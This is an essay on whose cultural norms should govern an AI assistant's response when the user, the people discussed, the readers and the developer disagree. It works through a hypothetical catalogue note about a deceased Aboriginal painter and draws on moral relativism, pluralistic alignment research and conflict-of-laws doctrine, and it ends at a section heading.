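# Which community's norms govern an AI response when user, audience and subject differ

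## The communities involved in a single AI response

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Many of its answers are about people other than the user, and many reach readers who never used the assistant. One answer can therefore involve the communities of the user, the people discussed and the eventual readers, as well as that of the country where a company offers the assistant. Communities differ over what a writer may, should or must not say, for instance about religion, family or the dead.

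Researchers call an assistant's capacity to respect such differences cultural alignment. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) defines it as the ability to adjust to specific cultural contexts and to respond in a way that reflects the values, opinions and knowledge relevant to "that culture". This definition refers to a single culture, so it does not specify whose values the response should reflect when a request involves four cultures that disagree. Courts face a similar difficulty when a dispute involves the laws of several countries, and the field of conflict of laws has methods for dealing with it.

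### The catalogue case

This case is hypothetical, though the customs in it are real. A British-born curator living in Singapore is preparing an online catalogue that people all over the world will read. She asks an AI assistant made by a US company for a short note on an Aboriginal Australian painter who died last month. She gives the assistant the painter's name and plans to put a portrait beside the note. She has not heard from the family. To her, naming the dead honours them, and leaving out the name would look like a slight or an oversight.

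In many Aboriginal communities the same note could cause distress, since relatives of the dead person can also read an online catalogue. *Indigenous cultural protocols*, guidance from Australia's multicultural public broadcaster SBS, explains that communities in many areas restrict the reproduction of a dead person's name and photograph during mourning, for a period that each community determines. Services Australia, the federal agency that runs welfare payments, treats such a name as extremely sensitive information. Its *Indigenous naming conventions* says that in many communities it is important not to ask close relatives to discuss the name, write it down or see it in writing.

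The custom is common but not universal. "Aboriginal" is a broad term for many nations, and SBS's *The Greater Perspective* (2025), the broadcaster's rules for programme makers, states that they have no single mourning protocol. Families, clans and communities hold different views on how and when the media may refer to someone who has died. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples* notes that some communities now accept the use of a name, an image or both, while others still ask for neither. CRA's *Commercial Radio Guidelines 2026* (2026), the Australian radio industry's guidance, says "Practices vary; do not assume." An assistant that applied one rule to every recently dead Aboriginal person, whether withholding the name or printing it, would go against some communities' practices.

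Australian guidance handles this variety by referring the writer to the family. SBS recommends that broadcasters withhold the name and image until they have confirmed the family's wishes. They can do this through a member of the wider family or an Indigenous media service with ties to the community, since a grieving household may find a call from every media outlet intrusive. Families often give permission, sometimes on exact terms. SBS's *Media Guidelines and Cultural Protocols* (2026) describes a service where, at the family's request, only NITV, SBS's Indigenous channel, could film inside the venue. Other broadcasters received a 24-hour licence to use the footage in their reports, and the family kept the copyright in perpetuity. Families may also not give permission, and the *Gulanga Good Practice Guide* from ACTCOSS, a council of community organisations in Canberra, warns that a family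 may ask an organisation to take an image down from its website.

Writers and publishers have two options between printing the name and leaving it out. They can use a substitute, such as SBS's example, "the old man who painted". Some substitute names are regional, and Services Australia tells its readers to use those only where appropriate, because people from elsewhere will not know them. They can also print the name under a warning, as the Australia Council for the Arts did in a guide that names Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who have died. The Australian Government Style Manual accepts such warnings as a mark of respect but adds that they do not replace consultation.

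### The roles in the case

The *user* is the person who asks the AI system for a response, here the curator. The *place of deployment* is the jurisdiction where the company offers the system and delivers the response, here Singapore, regardless of the user's nationality or the location of the company's offices. The *subject* is the person or group the response is about. Because the painter is dead, in practice the family and the community raise any objections to a note on the painter's behalf.

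The *audience* is everyone who reads the response. The curator reads it first. Once she publishes the note, it reaches a *downstream audience*, the people who read a text after the user copies, publishes, translates or reuses it. Nobody can list those readers while the assistant is writing.

The *developer* is the company that makes the assistant and sets its standing rules. In the catalogue case, the developer is also the deployer because it offers the assistant to the public. In other cases, a museum or a bank might deploy a system that another firm developed. Some companies use the word "developer" differently. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls itself the "platform" and uses "developer" for those who build products on its models.

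Developers also have their own norms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, with the platform first, the developer (in OpenAI's sense) second and the user third. The painter's family and the catalogue's readers give the assistant no instructions, so they have no rank in this order. However, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists among the company's aims that its models should not seriously harm users "or others", which covers them. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* allows a local version to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. How that standard applies to the catalogue is debatable, because a note without the painter's name contains no false statement but gives readers less information.

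The table shows what each community would want the note to do. It is based on the assumptions that Singapore has no settled norm on naming a foreign painter who has died and that the US company's standard resembles OpenAI's.

| Role | In the catalogue case | What the note should do by that community's norms |
|---|---|---|
| User | The curator, by her British upbringing | Name the painter in full, as an honour |
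| Place of deployment | Singapore | Nothing in particular |
| Subject | The painter, with family and community | In many communities, omit the name and portrait for a time unless the family agrees; in others, print them |
| Audience | Readers of the catalogue worldwide | No single demand: many expect a name, some expect its absence or a warning |
| Developer | The US company | Give the facts accurately and adapt only language and tone |

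If the painter's community observes the custom, the first and third rows conflict, because the note cannot both print the name and omit it. The rows also overlap, since a niece of the painter who reads the catalogue belongs to both the subject's community and the audience, and the curator has ties to both Britain and Singapore.

### Norms, laws, preferences and facts

Some disagreements about the note are not conflicts between norms. A *norm* is a shared expectation in a community about what may, should or must not be said or done. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) similarly describes norms as a group's rules on what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and notes that these rules can guide behaviour without being written down. Norms exist through people's attitudes. *When in Rome* (Valentini, 2016) describes a norm of this kind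 as a widely accepted "ought", "may" or "ought not".

Norms also belong to particular groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) quote a definition by the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues that says a principle is a norm *within a group* only if a significant proportion of the group's members hold the matching attitudes. Avoiding the name can therefore be a norm in the painter's community but not in the curator's, without either being mistaken.

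Shared behaviour alone does not make a norm. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so this is a common habit rather than a norm. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a method for generating descriptions of cultural norms, similarly instructs its AI model that the behaviour in a story is not itself evidence of the local convention. If an earlier catalogue left out a dead painter's name, its editor may have been following a norm, granting one family's request or making a mistake.

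A *law* is a rule that a state makes and enforces. Philosophers sometimes count laws as norms. According to the review *Explaining Norms* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book by Brennan and colleagues treats laws as formal norms and social and moral norms as informal ones. Here "norm" means only the informal kind, because laws and informal norms can set different requirements for the same catalogue entry. SBS separates legal consent from cultural consent for this reason. Australian copyright law may protect a contemporary painting that features traditional symbols, but it does not recognise a community's claim, under customary lore, to protect its traditional artwork and symbols. The curator could hold every licence the law requires for the pictures and still lack the family's agreement to the name.

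A *preference* belongs to one person. A norm is not a sum of preferences, because people can keep expecting it to hold when few of them personally want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how language models handle clashes between a local norm and a personal wish. It gave six models, most of them small, thousands of social situations containing such a clash, such as an Indian dining custom of waiting for the host when a guest wants to start while the food is hot. Mistral's model almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the situation wanted to depart from it, while Meta's Llama allowed the personal wish most often. The models had to choose between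 two options, which leaves out the compromises people make in life, but the results show that following the norm and following the person are separate policies and that models differ in which they favor.

Preferences and norms are harder to separate in the catalogue case than in those tests. Where a community's norm is to ask the family, the family's preference decides what the norm requires. If the relatives entitled to decide want the name in print, the community expects the note to include it, whereas a cousin's wish for the same thing has no special standing. The curator's wish to honour the painter may be hers alone, or it may reflect a norm among British curators, who would criticise a colleague's anonymous note.

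A *fact* is true or false whatever anyone expects. The date of the painter's death and the titles of the paintings are facts. Whether a given community avoids names is also a matter of fact, and an assistant can be wrong about it. But that fact does not determine whether the curator's note should comply.

### Two simpler cases

Suppose a teacher in Leeds asks an AI assistant to write a paragraph for the printed school newsletter about the school's caretaker, a local man who died last month. A British company makes the assistant and offers it in Britain. The teacher, the caretaker's family, the parents who read the newsletter and the company all expect the paragraph to name him and say something kind, so the assistant can follow custom without deciding whose custom it is following. The widow may still prefer no notice, and the teacher may have the date of death wrong, but those are matters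 of preference and fact.

Suppose only the subject changes, and the paragraph is now about a recently deceased Aboriginal painter who once spent a term at the school as a visiting artist. The painter's community avoids the names of the recently dead, and the family has not given permission to use the name. The user, the place of deployment, the readers and the developer still share one norm, but the subject's community has another. This is the simplest form of the conflict. The catalogue case adds a user with ties to two countries and an audience that has no common norm.

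### The two questions

Both versions of the painter's case raise the question of which community's norm applies to the response. Evaluators of AI systems usually choose the community in advance. *CAReDiO* (2025), a method for training models on cultural data, has raters score a response from 1 to 5 against one "target culture", with the lowest score for a response that reflects the core values of a different culture. A catalogue note that printed the name could score well with the curator's culture as the target and badly with the painter's. Borah and colleagues also decided in advance, taking the local norm in each situation from the country of the person on the receiving end. An assistant answering the curator is not given a target culture. It would need what lawyers call a choice rule, which selects a community by a connecting factor such as the user's residence or the place of publication.

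It is also unclear whether any rule for choosing a community can give one answer. SBS has written protocols, Indigenous staff and a specialist channel, NITV, but still expects its outlets to differ over the death of a well-known Indigenous Australian. NITV may withhold the name and image until it has confirmed the custom, while the other SBS platforms, which have their own audiences, ask NITV about their options and may report the death differently. The curator's assistant, however, has to write one note for all its readers. A rule might select one community whose members agree about the name, several communities at once, or one community whose families disagree.

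## Why respecting cultural difference leaves open whose norms apply

The instruction to respect cultural differences gives an AI system clear guidance when everyone involved in a response shares the same norms. When they do not, the instruction is incomplete. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system should respect the norms of each community that its response involves.
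2. One response can involve several communities.
3. Those communities' norms can require incompatible things.
4. Therefore, the duty of respect does not by itself determine the response.

A response respects every community only if every community's norms allow it. If there is such a response, the assistant can give it without choosing between communities. Otherwise, every possible response breaks some community's norm, and a duty to respect all communities gives no reason to break one norm rather than another. One response may still be better than the rest, but for a reason other than the duty of respect.

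### Testing the premises

Respecting a norm can mean following it or only taking it into account. An assistant can consistently take two incompatible norms into account, but a duty to do so determines even less about what it should write than a duty to follow norms does.

Moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's standards, does not work as a basis for the duty of respect, though some people use it as one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains, if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some and false in others. The philosopher David Wong offers a better basis. He argues that morality has to promote cooperation and that some serious disagreements are inevitable, so any adequate morality must include "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive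 relations with people one disagrees with, which includes learning from them and compromising with them. An assistant following this principle would look for a compromise between the curator and the painter's family, but the principle does not determine which of them should give up more.

The duty to respect cultural difference cannot cover every norm either. Tilley (1998), in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, imagines a culture whose custom is to show contempt for neighbouring societies and disrupt their way of life. Nobody can follow that custom and also respect the neighbours. Wong and the philosopher Philippa Foot both hold that human nature limits which moralities can be true, but that more than one can be. These limits could exclude the custom of contempt, but they would probably not settle whether to name a dead painter, because neither using the name nor avoiding it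 conflicts with a basic human need.

One objection to the second premise is that a community's norms apply only to its own members, as with a religious fast, which a non-believer does not break by eating lunch. If all norms were like this, an assistant could ignore the norms of the people it writes about. But communities often expect outsiders to follow their norms too. For example, some Indigenous communities try to make outside developers negotiate under traditional land tenure (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*). Norms about naming the dead can also concern outsiders, because a stranger's catalogue that names a dead person can distress the relatives. A community's expectation does not settle whether outsiders should comply.

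The third premise is true of fewer cases than it may seem. If one community permits a name and another forbids it, leaving the name out breaks neither community's norm. The norms are incompatible only if one community requires what another forbids, as when the curator's peers would take the omission as a slight. A policy of leaving out whatever any community forbids fails in such cases, and it also withholds things that people in more permissive communities are free to say.

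### Tact, explanation and several views

Another reply is that most conflicts dissolve in practice because a skilful writer can nearly always find a response that every community accepts.

Tact helps when the norms concern the manner of a response, such as how to word a criticism. But communities also disagree about what is tactful. Leibo and colleagues note that people in some settings value bluntness as honesty, while people in others expect indirectness and attention to rank.

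Explaining the other community's norm helps when the user does not know about it. The assistant can describe the mourning custom to the curator, who may then decide to contact the family. But if she still wants the name, the assistant has to either write it or refuse. If it leaves the decision to her, it is still choosing between the communities, because it gives the user the final say.

Presenting several views works well for questions about what people believe or do. For example, an answer about mourning customs can describe both naming the dead and avoiding their names. This approach does not work when the norm applies to the text itself, because a note that offers one version with the name and one without still contains the name. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also warn in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that presenting several views can create false balance if the range of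 reasonable views is badly defined.

These techniques resolve many conflicts, and an assistant should try them before choosing between communities. How many conflicts remain is an empirical question, but the argument holds as long as some do.

### Agent-relativism and appraiser-relativism

Moral relativism ties moral standards to particular groups, but its two main versions differ on which group's norms apply. Under *agent-relativism*, an act is right if it accords with the norms of the group of the person who performs it. Under *appraiser-relativism*, a moral judgment is true if it accords with the norms of the group of the person who makes it. In Tilley's example, Ruth does something that her culture accepts and Chen's culture condemns, and Chen calls it wrong. Chen's statement is true under appraiser-relativism and false under agent-relativism.

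Tilley rejects both versions of relativism. Agent-relativism implies that someone who peacefully resists racial discrimination does wrong if her culture's norms prescribe that discrimination. Appraiser-relativism implies that Juan could tell Yoko that her statement "abortion is right" is true, and also that abortion is not right, without contradicting himself.

The philosopher David Lyons examined this problem of contradiction in 1976. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* explains his argument with the example of Claudia, who has an abortion. Alice judges that the abortion was wrong and Barbara that it was not, each in line with her own group's norms. Under appraiser-relativism both judgments are valid, although they appear to contradict each other. Agent-relativism seems to avoid the problem because only the norms of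 Claudia's group count. But Lyons points out that Claudia may belong to two groups with conflicting norms, so agent-relativism may also have to accept both judgments.

Lyons considers several ways for a relativist to avoid the contradiction. One is to claim only that both women's judgments are justified, just as two people with different evidence can both be justified when one predicts rain and the other predicts no rain. This is coherent, but someone who believes in a single moral truth can accept it too, because both predictions can be justified even though at most one is correct. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgments, unlike predictions, can be justified but never objectively correct. Lyons doubts that this makes sense, since people understand what a justified judgment is partly by contrast with a correct one.

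Another way is to reinterpret what the women mean. Perhaps Alice means that the abortion violated her group's norms, and Barbara means that it did not violate hers. Both statements can be true, but then the women are not disagreeing. If both condemned the abortion, they would not be agreeing either, since each would be making a claim about a different group. A relativist can reply that the women's attitudes still conflict. Lyons answers that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs, and under this interpretation their beliefs are compatible.

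Relativists have other replies. Stojanovic, in *(Metaethical) Relativism*, describes a version in which a moral sentence always has the same content but can be true under one set of norms and false under another. This avoids the contradiction because the sentence is never both true and false under the same norms. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, a chapter by J. David Velleman, discusses the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, two communities that disagree about female circumcision. According to relativism, they don't dispute the truth of any proposition, but they still have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women.

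These replies may make relativism coherent, but they do not determine what an assistant should write. A relativist can consistently call a note right by one group's standards and wrong by another's, but the assistant would need to know which group's standards to use before it could act on that description.

### Which group is a person's group?

Even if only one person's norms counted, it might be unclear which group's norms those were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people belong to many groups at once, including religions, nations and ethnic groups, and that someone's religion and nationality may have opposite values on abortion. It concludes that choosing the relevant group is itself a morally significant question and that there appears to be "no objective map" dividing the world into such groups. A relativist could use each individual's own standards instead, but would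 then give up moral truths shared by a group, which many relativists see as the main attraction of their view.

Sturgeon (1994) observes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism* that sympathetic discussions of relativism have concentrated on a simpler case, in which one fairly self-contained and culturally uniform society considers the values of another. He finds relativism more troubling in practice when people who disagree deal with each other regularly. The curator has ties to two countries, so she does not fit the simpler case.

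It can also be unclear whether a relativist means the judge's group or the group being judged. Tilley discusses the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who wrote that evaluations are relative to "the cultural background out of which they arise". Suppose an outsider says that polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several men, is right for the western Pahari. Herskovits's formula suggests that the outsider's background determines whether this is true, but Tilley points out that other remarks by Herskovits suggest the Pahari's background does. An instruction to "respect culture" is similarly ambiguous.

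Neither version of relativism mentions the people an act affects or the readers of a text. In the catalogue case, the agent could be the curator, who requests and publishes the note, or the company whose system writes it. Agent-relativism gives the painter's family no role in either case. Under appraiser-relativism, relatives and readers count only when they judge the note, and the standards then vary from judge to judge. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman describes a broader view, in which moral judgments refer implicitly to the speaker, "some other person" or some group. This could include the subject's community or the readers', but the view includes no rule for when it should. Relativists were trying to explain what makes moral judgments true or justified, so their theories understandably lack a rule for writers.

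### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* study how AI systems should represent people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic alignment, each of which requires the developer or user to specify a population or perspective.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model answers a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. When norms conflict, whether an answer counts as reasonable will often depend on the second criterion, and so on which population the developer surveys. Suppose an answer needs 10% support to count as reasonable. If 40% of the painter's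 community and 2% of the world's population would leave the name out, then leaving it out counts as reasonable if the developer surveys the community, but not if it surveys the world.

Given a question and an attribute, such as a culture or a school of thought, a *steerably pluralistic* model produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. It prints the name if a user steers it towards the curator's norms, and omits it if the user steers it towards the norms of a community that avoids names. Both responses are faithful, and the definition gives no rule for choosing the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues add that people within a chosen population may still disagree.

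A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population *G* would. If 60% of *G* would print the name, the model prints it in about 60% of its responses. This is useful for simulating a population, for example when testing a survey, but less useful for a catalogue that prints a single note. The definition also takes *G* as given, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general model such as ChatGPT.

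Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat whose norms apply as a separate choice. They call the people whose judgments define success the "human reference" and state that the objective alone does not fully specify what a model should match. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first choose option A but only 20% of the second do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the combined population perfectly, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, so whether it succeeds depends on the reference.

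Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found that 29 met their requirement of specifying both an objective and a human reference based on data about real people. They divide references into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. These categories describe the type of group but not its role in a response. A model that matches opinion in Singapore could be following the norms of the user, the subject or the readers, depending on which of them live there.

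### Proposals for choosing the reference

Some recent work chooses one party as the reference. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, define cultural reasoning partly as adjusting a model's output to "the expectations of individual users". *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly describes steerable pluralism as conditioning on "explicit user attributes", although Sorensen and colleagues' definition allows attributes unrelated to the user. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) instead examines whether a model adopts the policy of the organisation that deploys it.

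The user's expectations and the organisation's policy each give the assistant a definite standard. The first is sensible for advice about the user's own life, and the second for decisions the organisation is entitled to make. But a catalogue note could satisfy the curator and the company and still distress the painter's family. Choosing a standard also does not guarantee that the model follows it. In one domain, *Whose Alignment?* found that models had similar output accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision processes matched the organisation's. Checking only the outputs can therefore fail to reveal whose values a model is applying.

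Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what is appropriate depends on the situation, the person's role and the culture. They define norms by patterns of social approval and disapproval, so a developer could identify a community's norms by finding out what its members approve of and criticise. The theory also explains why a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently. This may be enough when a response stays in one setting. But when a response moves between communities, one may criticise it for including a name and another for leaving it out, and by this definition both have a norm. The theory also describes how people combine guidance from different social circles into a single preference, but it does not establish which circle should count for more.

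The group's 2025 paper proposes four principles for AI systems: contextual grounding, community customisation, continual adaptation and polycentric governance (several centres of authority rather than one). Customisation works if each community can have its own version of a system or text, but it does not help with the curator's catalogue, which has one version for everyone.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies remain stable through practical ways of managing conflict, such as courts, legislatures and negotiation, and they do not expect communities to agree on their values. People may accept a court ruling against them, they argue, because they consider the process valid. If this is right, the curator and the painter's family would not have to agree about naming the dead, but they would need a procedure for choosing between their norms that both could accept.

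## How courts choose which law applies

The field of conflict of laws gives courts a procedure for choosing which law applies. *From Multiculturalism to Technique* (Knop, Michaels and Riles, 2012) describes it as the part of private law that deals with cases that have a "foreign element", meaning a connection to a legal system other than the court's own. Private law covers disputes between people or companies, for example over contracts, accidents and inheritances. The other legal system may be that of a foreign country or of another part of the same country, so a court in Maryland may have to apply the contract law of South Dakota.

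### A car crash in Egypt

In January 2010 Lady Brownlie and her husband, Sir Ian, were on a family holiday in Cairo. Deka Chambers' *The Supreme Court Judgment in FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC v Brownlie* (2021) recounts that she had booked a chauffeur-driven excursion by telephoning the hotel's concierge. The car left the road and crashed, killing Sir Ian and his daughter and seriously injuring Lady Brownlie and two children.

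Lady Brownlie sued for compensation in England. Her claim raised the questions of whether an English court had the power to decide it (*jurisdiction*) and which country's law the court should apply (*choice of law*). The answers can involve different countries. The summary in the UK Supreme Court's *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC (Appellant) v Brownlie* shows that she sought a trial in England of claims governed by Egyptian law. The Egyptian company she was suing objected that the crash had not happened in England. According to UKSC Blog's *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC (Appellant) v Brownlie (Respondent)* (2021), the Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal. A majority of the judges accepted that she could sue in England because she had continued to suffer harm from the crash after she came home.

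Jurisdiction concerns whether it is fair to make the defendant answer a claim in a particular country, while choice of law concerns which rules should decide who wins. The two are linked because each court follows its own choice-of-law rules. Roosevelt (1999), in *The Myth of Choice of Law*, points out that different US states will therefore give different answers on the same facts. A claimant can sometimes gain by choosing where to sue.

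### The steps of the analysis

A court that has jurisdiction over a case like Lady Brownlie's goes through six steps:

1. The court notices that the case has a foreign element. Lady Brownlie sued in England, but the crash happened in Egypt and the company was Egyptian.
2. It decides what kind of issue the case raises, which lawyers call *characterisation*. Lady Brownlie claimed both in contract, because she had booked the tour, and in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as careless driving. Contract and tort have different choice rules.
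3. It finds the *connecting factor* in the choice rule for that kind of issue. For most torts, the European Union's Rome II regulation, which applied in England in 2010, uses the country where the damage occurs.
4. It uses the connecting factor to identify the applicable law. Rome II disregards the indirect consequences of an accident, so Lady Brownlie's later suffering in England does not count here, and the applicable law is Egypt's.
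5. It checks whether the foreign rule offends the basic principles of the *forum*, the place where the court sits. Under this *public policy exception*, the House of Lords in 2002 refused to recognise an Iraqi decree that had dissolved Kuwait's national airline and given its aircraft to Iraq's.
6. It applies the chosen law to the facts. Egyptian law determines whether the company is liable, while the English court keeps its own procedure. A party who relies on Egyptian law normally has to prove its content.

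Characterisation can decide a case by itself. Courts always use their own rules of procedure, so a court that classes a foreign rule as procedural will not apply it. Suppose a foreign country gives accident victims one year to sue and the court's own country gives them three. A victim who sues after two years can go ahead if the court treats time limits as procedural, but the claim fails if the court treats them as part of the foreign law of torts.

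### Connecting factors and the reasons for them

Each connecting factor links a person or event to one legal system. The table gives six common ones with the usual reason for each.

| Connecting factor | What the court looks for | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The country of which the person is a citizen | A state may protect its citizens wherever they are, and citizenship is usually easy to prove |
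| Domicile | The person's permanent home in the eyes of the law | A state may protect the people settled there, who are likely to know its law |
| Habitual residence | Where the person actually lives | It reflects the person's present life and requires less inquiry into intentions than domicile |
| Place of the act | Where the person did the thing in dispute | People can follow local rules when they act |
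| Place of the harm | Where the injury happened | A community can expect anyone who causes injury there to meet its standards |
| The parties' own choice | The law that the parties named, usually in a contract | They know in advance which law will apply and can plan for it |

The purpose of a rule can determine which factor suits it. *A Critique of the Choice-of-Law Problem* (Cavers, 1933) quotes the American law professor Ernest Lorenzen, who used the example of capacity, a person's legal power to make a contract. If a state mainly wants to protect its citizens or residents from bad bargains, it will probably use nationality or domicile, so that the protection follows them abroad. If it mainly wants local transactions to be secure, it will use the place where the parties made the contract, so that a shopkeeper need not ask where each customer comes from.

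The German scholar Gerhard Kegel gave reasons for choosing a law that do not depend on its content. Banu's *Conflicting Justice in Conflict of Laws* reports his view that people may have an interest in being governed by a law they know. Likewise, everyone benefits if all those involved in an accident, including bystanders, can follow the standards of the place where it occurs.

The parties' own choice of law is the hardest factor to justify. Almost all legal systems now allow it, as Lehmann (2011) notes in *From Conflict of Laws to Global Justice*. However, if choice-of-law rules are about which state has authority over a dispute, it is unclear why two private people should be able to settle that. Lehmann answers that these rules should serve the needs of individuals rather than resolve contests between states. Even on that view, the parties' choice works only where people deal with each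 other by agreement. The victim of a car crash, for example, has usually made no agreement with the driver.

The factor a court uses to choose the law can determine whether an injured person is compensated. In an example from the publisher's description of Cavers's *The Choice-of-Law Process*, a New York nature society takes its campers on a trip to Massachusetts, where its driver's carelessness seriously injures one of them. The camper can recover compensation from the society under New York law, which applies if the court goes by where the society and its camp are based, but not under Massachusetts law, which applies if the court goes by where the harm occurred.

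### Why a court would apply foreign law

Judges ordinarily apply the law of their own state, so theorists have had to explain why they should ever apply another state's. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice who published an influential treatise on the subject in 1834, based his explanation on *comity*, the respect that states voluntarily show each other's laws. In his view, no state has to give effect to foreign law, but doing so is in each state's interest, partly because other states may reciprocate.

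Comity explains why a sovereign state might apply foreign law without giving up any authority. It is less useful for explaining when a court must do so, since a state that acts voluntarily can also decline. Cavers quotes a 1923 American judgment that described comity as "not a right but a courtesy". He adds that judges usually recited this formula just before refusing to apply foreign law.

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny started from the legal relationship instead of the state. In his 1849 treatise, he argued that each relationship, such as a marriage or a debt, has a "seat" in one legal system, and that courts should apply that system's law even if it is foreign. The seat of a dispute over land is where the land lies, but the seat is harder to identify for a contract that two people negotiate by telephone from different countries. Savigny reasoned that countries whose people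 deal with each other belong to a legal community, in which a case should have the same outcome wherever someone brings it. According to Lehmann, the search for a relationship's seat, or the state with the closest connection to it, is still the prevalent approach in Europe.

According to the *vested rights* theory, courts never really apply foreign law. Its main proponent was Joseph Beale, the Harvard professor who drafted the first Restatement of Conflict of Laws (1934), an attempt to set out the law of the US states systematically. Beale held that a state's law operated only within its territory. On his view, when a driver in Ohio injures someone, Ohio law immediately gives the victim a right to compensation. The victim owns this right, much like personal property, and can take it to a court in another state. That court enforces the right and treats Ohio law only as a fact that explains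 how the victim acquired it. Roosevelt explains the theory in detail.

Beale needed a single place where each right arose, so he chose the place of the last event necessary for a legal claim. This could make the applicable law a matter of chance. If someone swallows poison at the start of a train journey through several states, the last event is falling ill, so the applicable law depends on which state the train is in at that moment.

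Beale's critics also attacked the idea of a vested right. Walter Wheeler Cook, a leading American legal realist, argued that a "right" is only a prediction of how judges will behave, so it cannot explain why they behave that way. Cavers noted that a court cannot enforce a vested right until it knows which state's law created it. The theory therefore assumes an answer to the question it is supposed to settle.

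Americans often describe vested rights as the traditional approach, going back to Joseph Story. Listwa and Brilmayer (2022), in *Jurisdictional Problems, Comity Solutions*, question that history and note that the theory assumed that two states' jurisdictions never overlap.

### Blind choice and Cavers's objection

Under both Savigny's and Beale's methods, the court chooses a legal system before considering what its law provides. Under a rule such as "apply the law of the place of the harm", the court chooses the same law whether it awards the victim large damages or none.

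Supporters considered this neutral because the judge does not have to decide which country's law is better. Banu quotes a version of this argument by Symeon Symeonides, a scholar of conflict of laws. Laws conflict because societies make different value judgments, so any choice between them will satisfy one society and disappoint another. If the judge chose the law with the "good" result, the disappointed society could complain that the judge had preferred the other's values. A rule based on geography gives it less reason to complain. It also lets people predict which law will apply and makes it harder for judges to favour their own country's law.

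In 1933, Cavers objected that a court using such a rule applies a "blindfold test", because the judge has to ignore both the content of the laws and the result of applying them. In his hypothetical example, a salesman in state A persuades a married woman under 21 to order some books. The publisher accepts the order at its office in state B and sends the books to her home. She pays for some of them and refuses to pay for the rest. Under state A's law, married women and minors cannot make binding contracts, but under state B's law they can. The publisher sues her in state A.

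A conventional court would look for a rule about which state's law governs capacity to contract. Suppose it adopts the law of the buyer's home, state A. The woman wins and gets the protection her home state intended, but the ruling frustrates a seller who may have dealt with her in good faith.

Cavers then reversed the two laws, so that the woman's contract binds her under state A's law but not under state B's. The rule still selects state A's law, but now the publisher wins. Cavers thought this result was obviously sensible, because he saw no good reason to penalise state B's publishers in other states for an outdated law at home. The original case was much harder, because the court had to weigh state A's policy of protecting her against the publisher's reasonable expectations. The buyer's residence and the place of the sale are the same in both versions. Only the content of the laws differs,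 and under the rule the judge must ignore it. Cavers concluded that no rule of this kind could reliably do justice in both situations.

Courts had found ways around their own rules, and Cavers took this as further evidence that the rules did not work. Courts could invoke public policy, class a foreign rule as procedural, or guess at what the parties had intended. In cases about usury, or unlawfully high interest, many courts upheld a loan if it was valid under the law of any state with a material connection to it. These devices often produced reasonable results, but judges who used them did not have to explain openly why one law was preferable.

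He proposed instead that the court examine the transaction, compare the competing rules and the result each would produce, and assess those results in light of the facts linking the case to each state. Those facts would include, for instance, whether the salesman had visited the woman at home or she had sent in a coupon, and whether the publisher was running a sales campaign in her state. The court would still have to apply an existing rule from one of those states and could not invent a compromise.

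Cavers expected critics to say that this would make the law unpredictable. He replied that the existing rules had not produced certainty either, and that decisions would become more stable as courts dealt with similar cases. But he accepted that judges in different states would disagree about how much protection married women needed, and that their opinions would affect the outcome. This is a substantial concession, because a main purpose of the blindfold was to keep judges' opinions from affecting the outcome. Cavers showed that a rule can be neutral between legal systems and still produce results that nobody would defend on their merits, but he did not explain how a judge could compare the laws without favouring one society's values.

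### State interests and the closest connection

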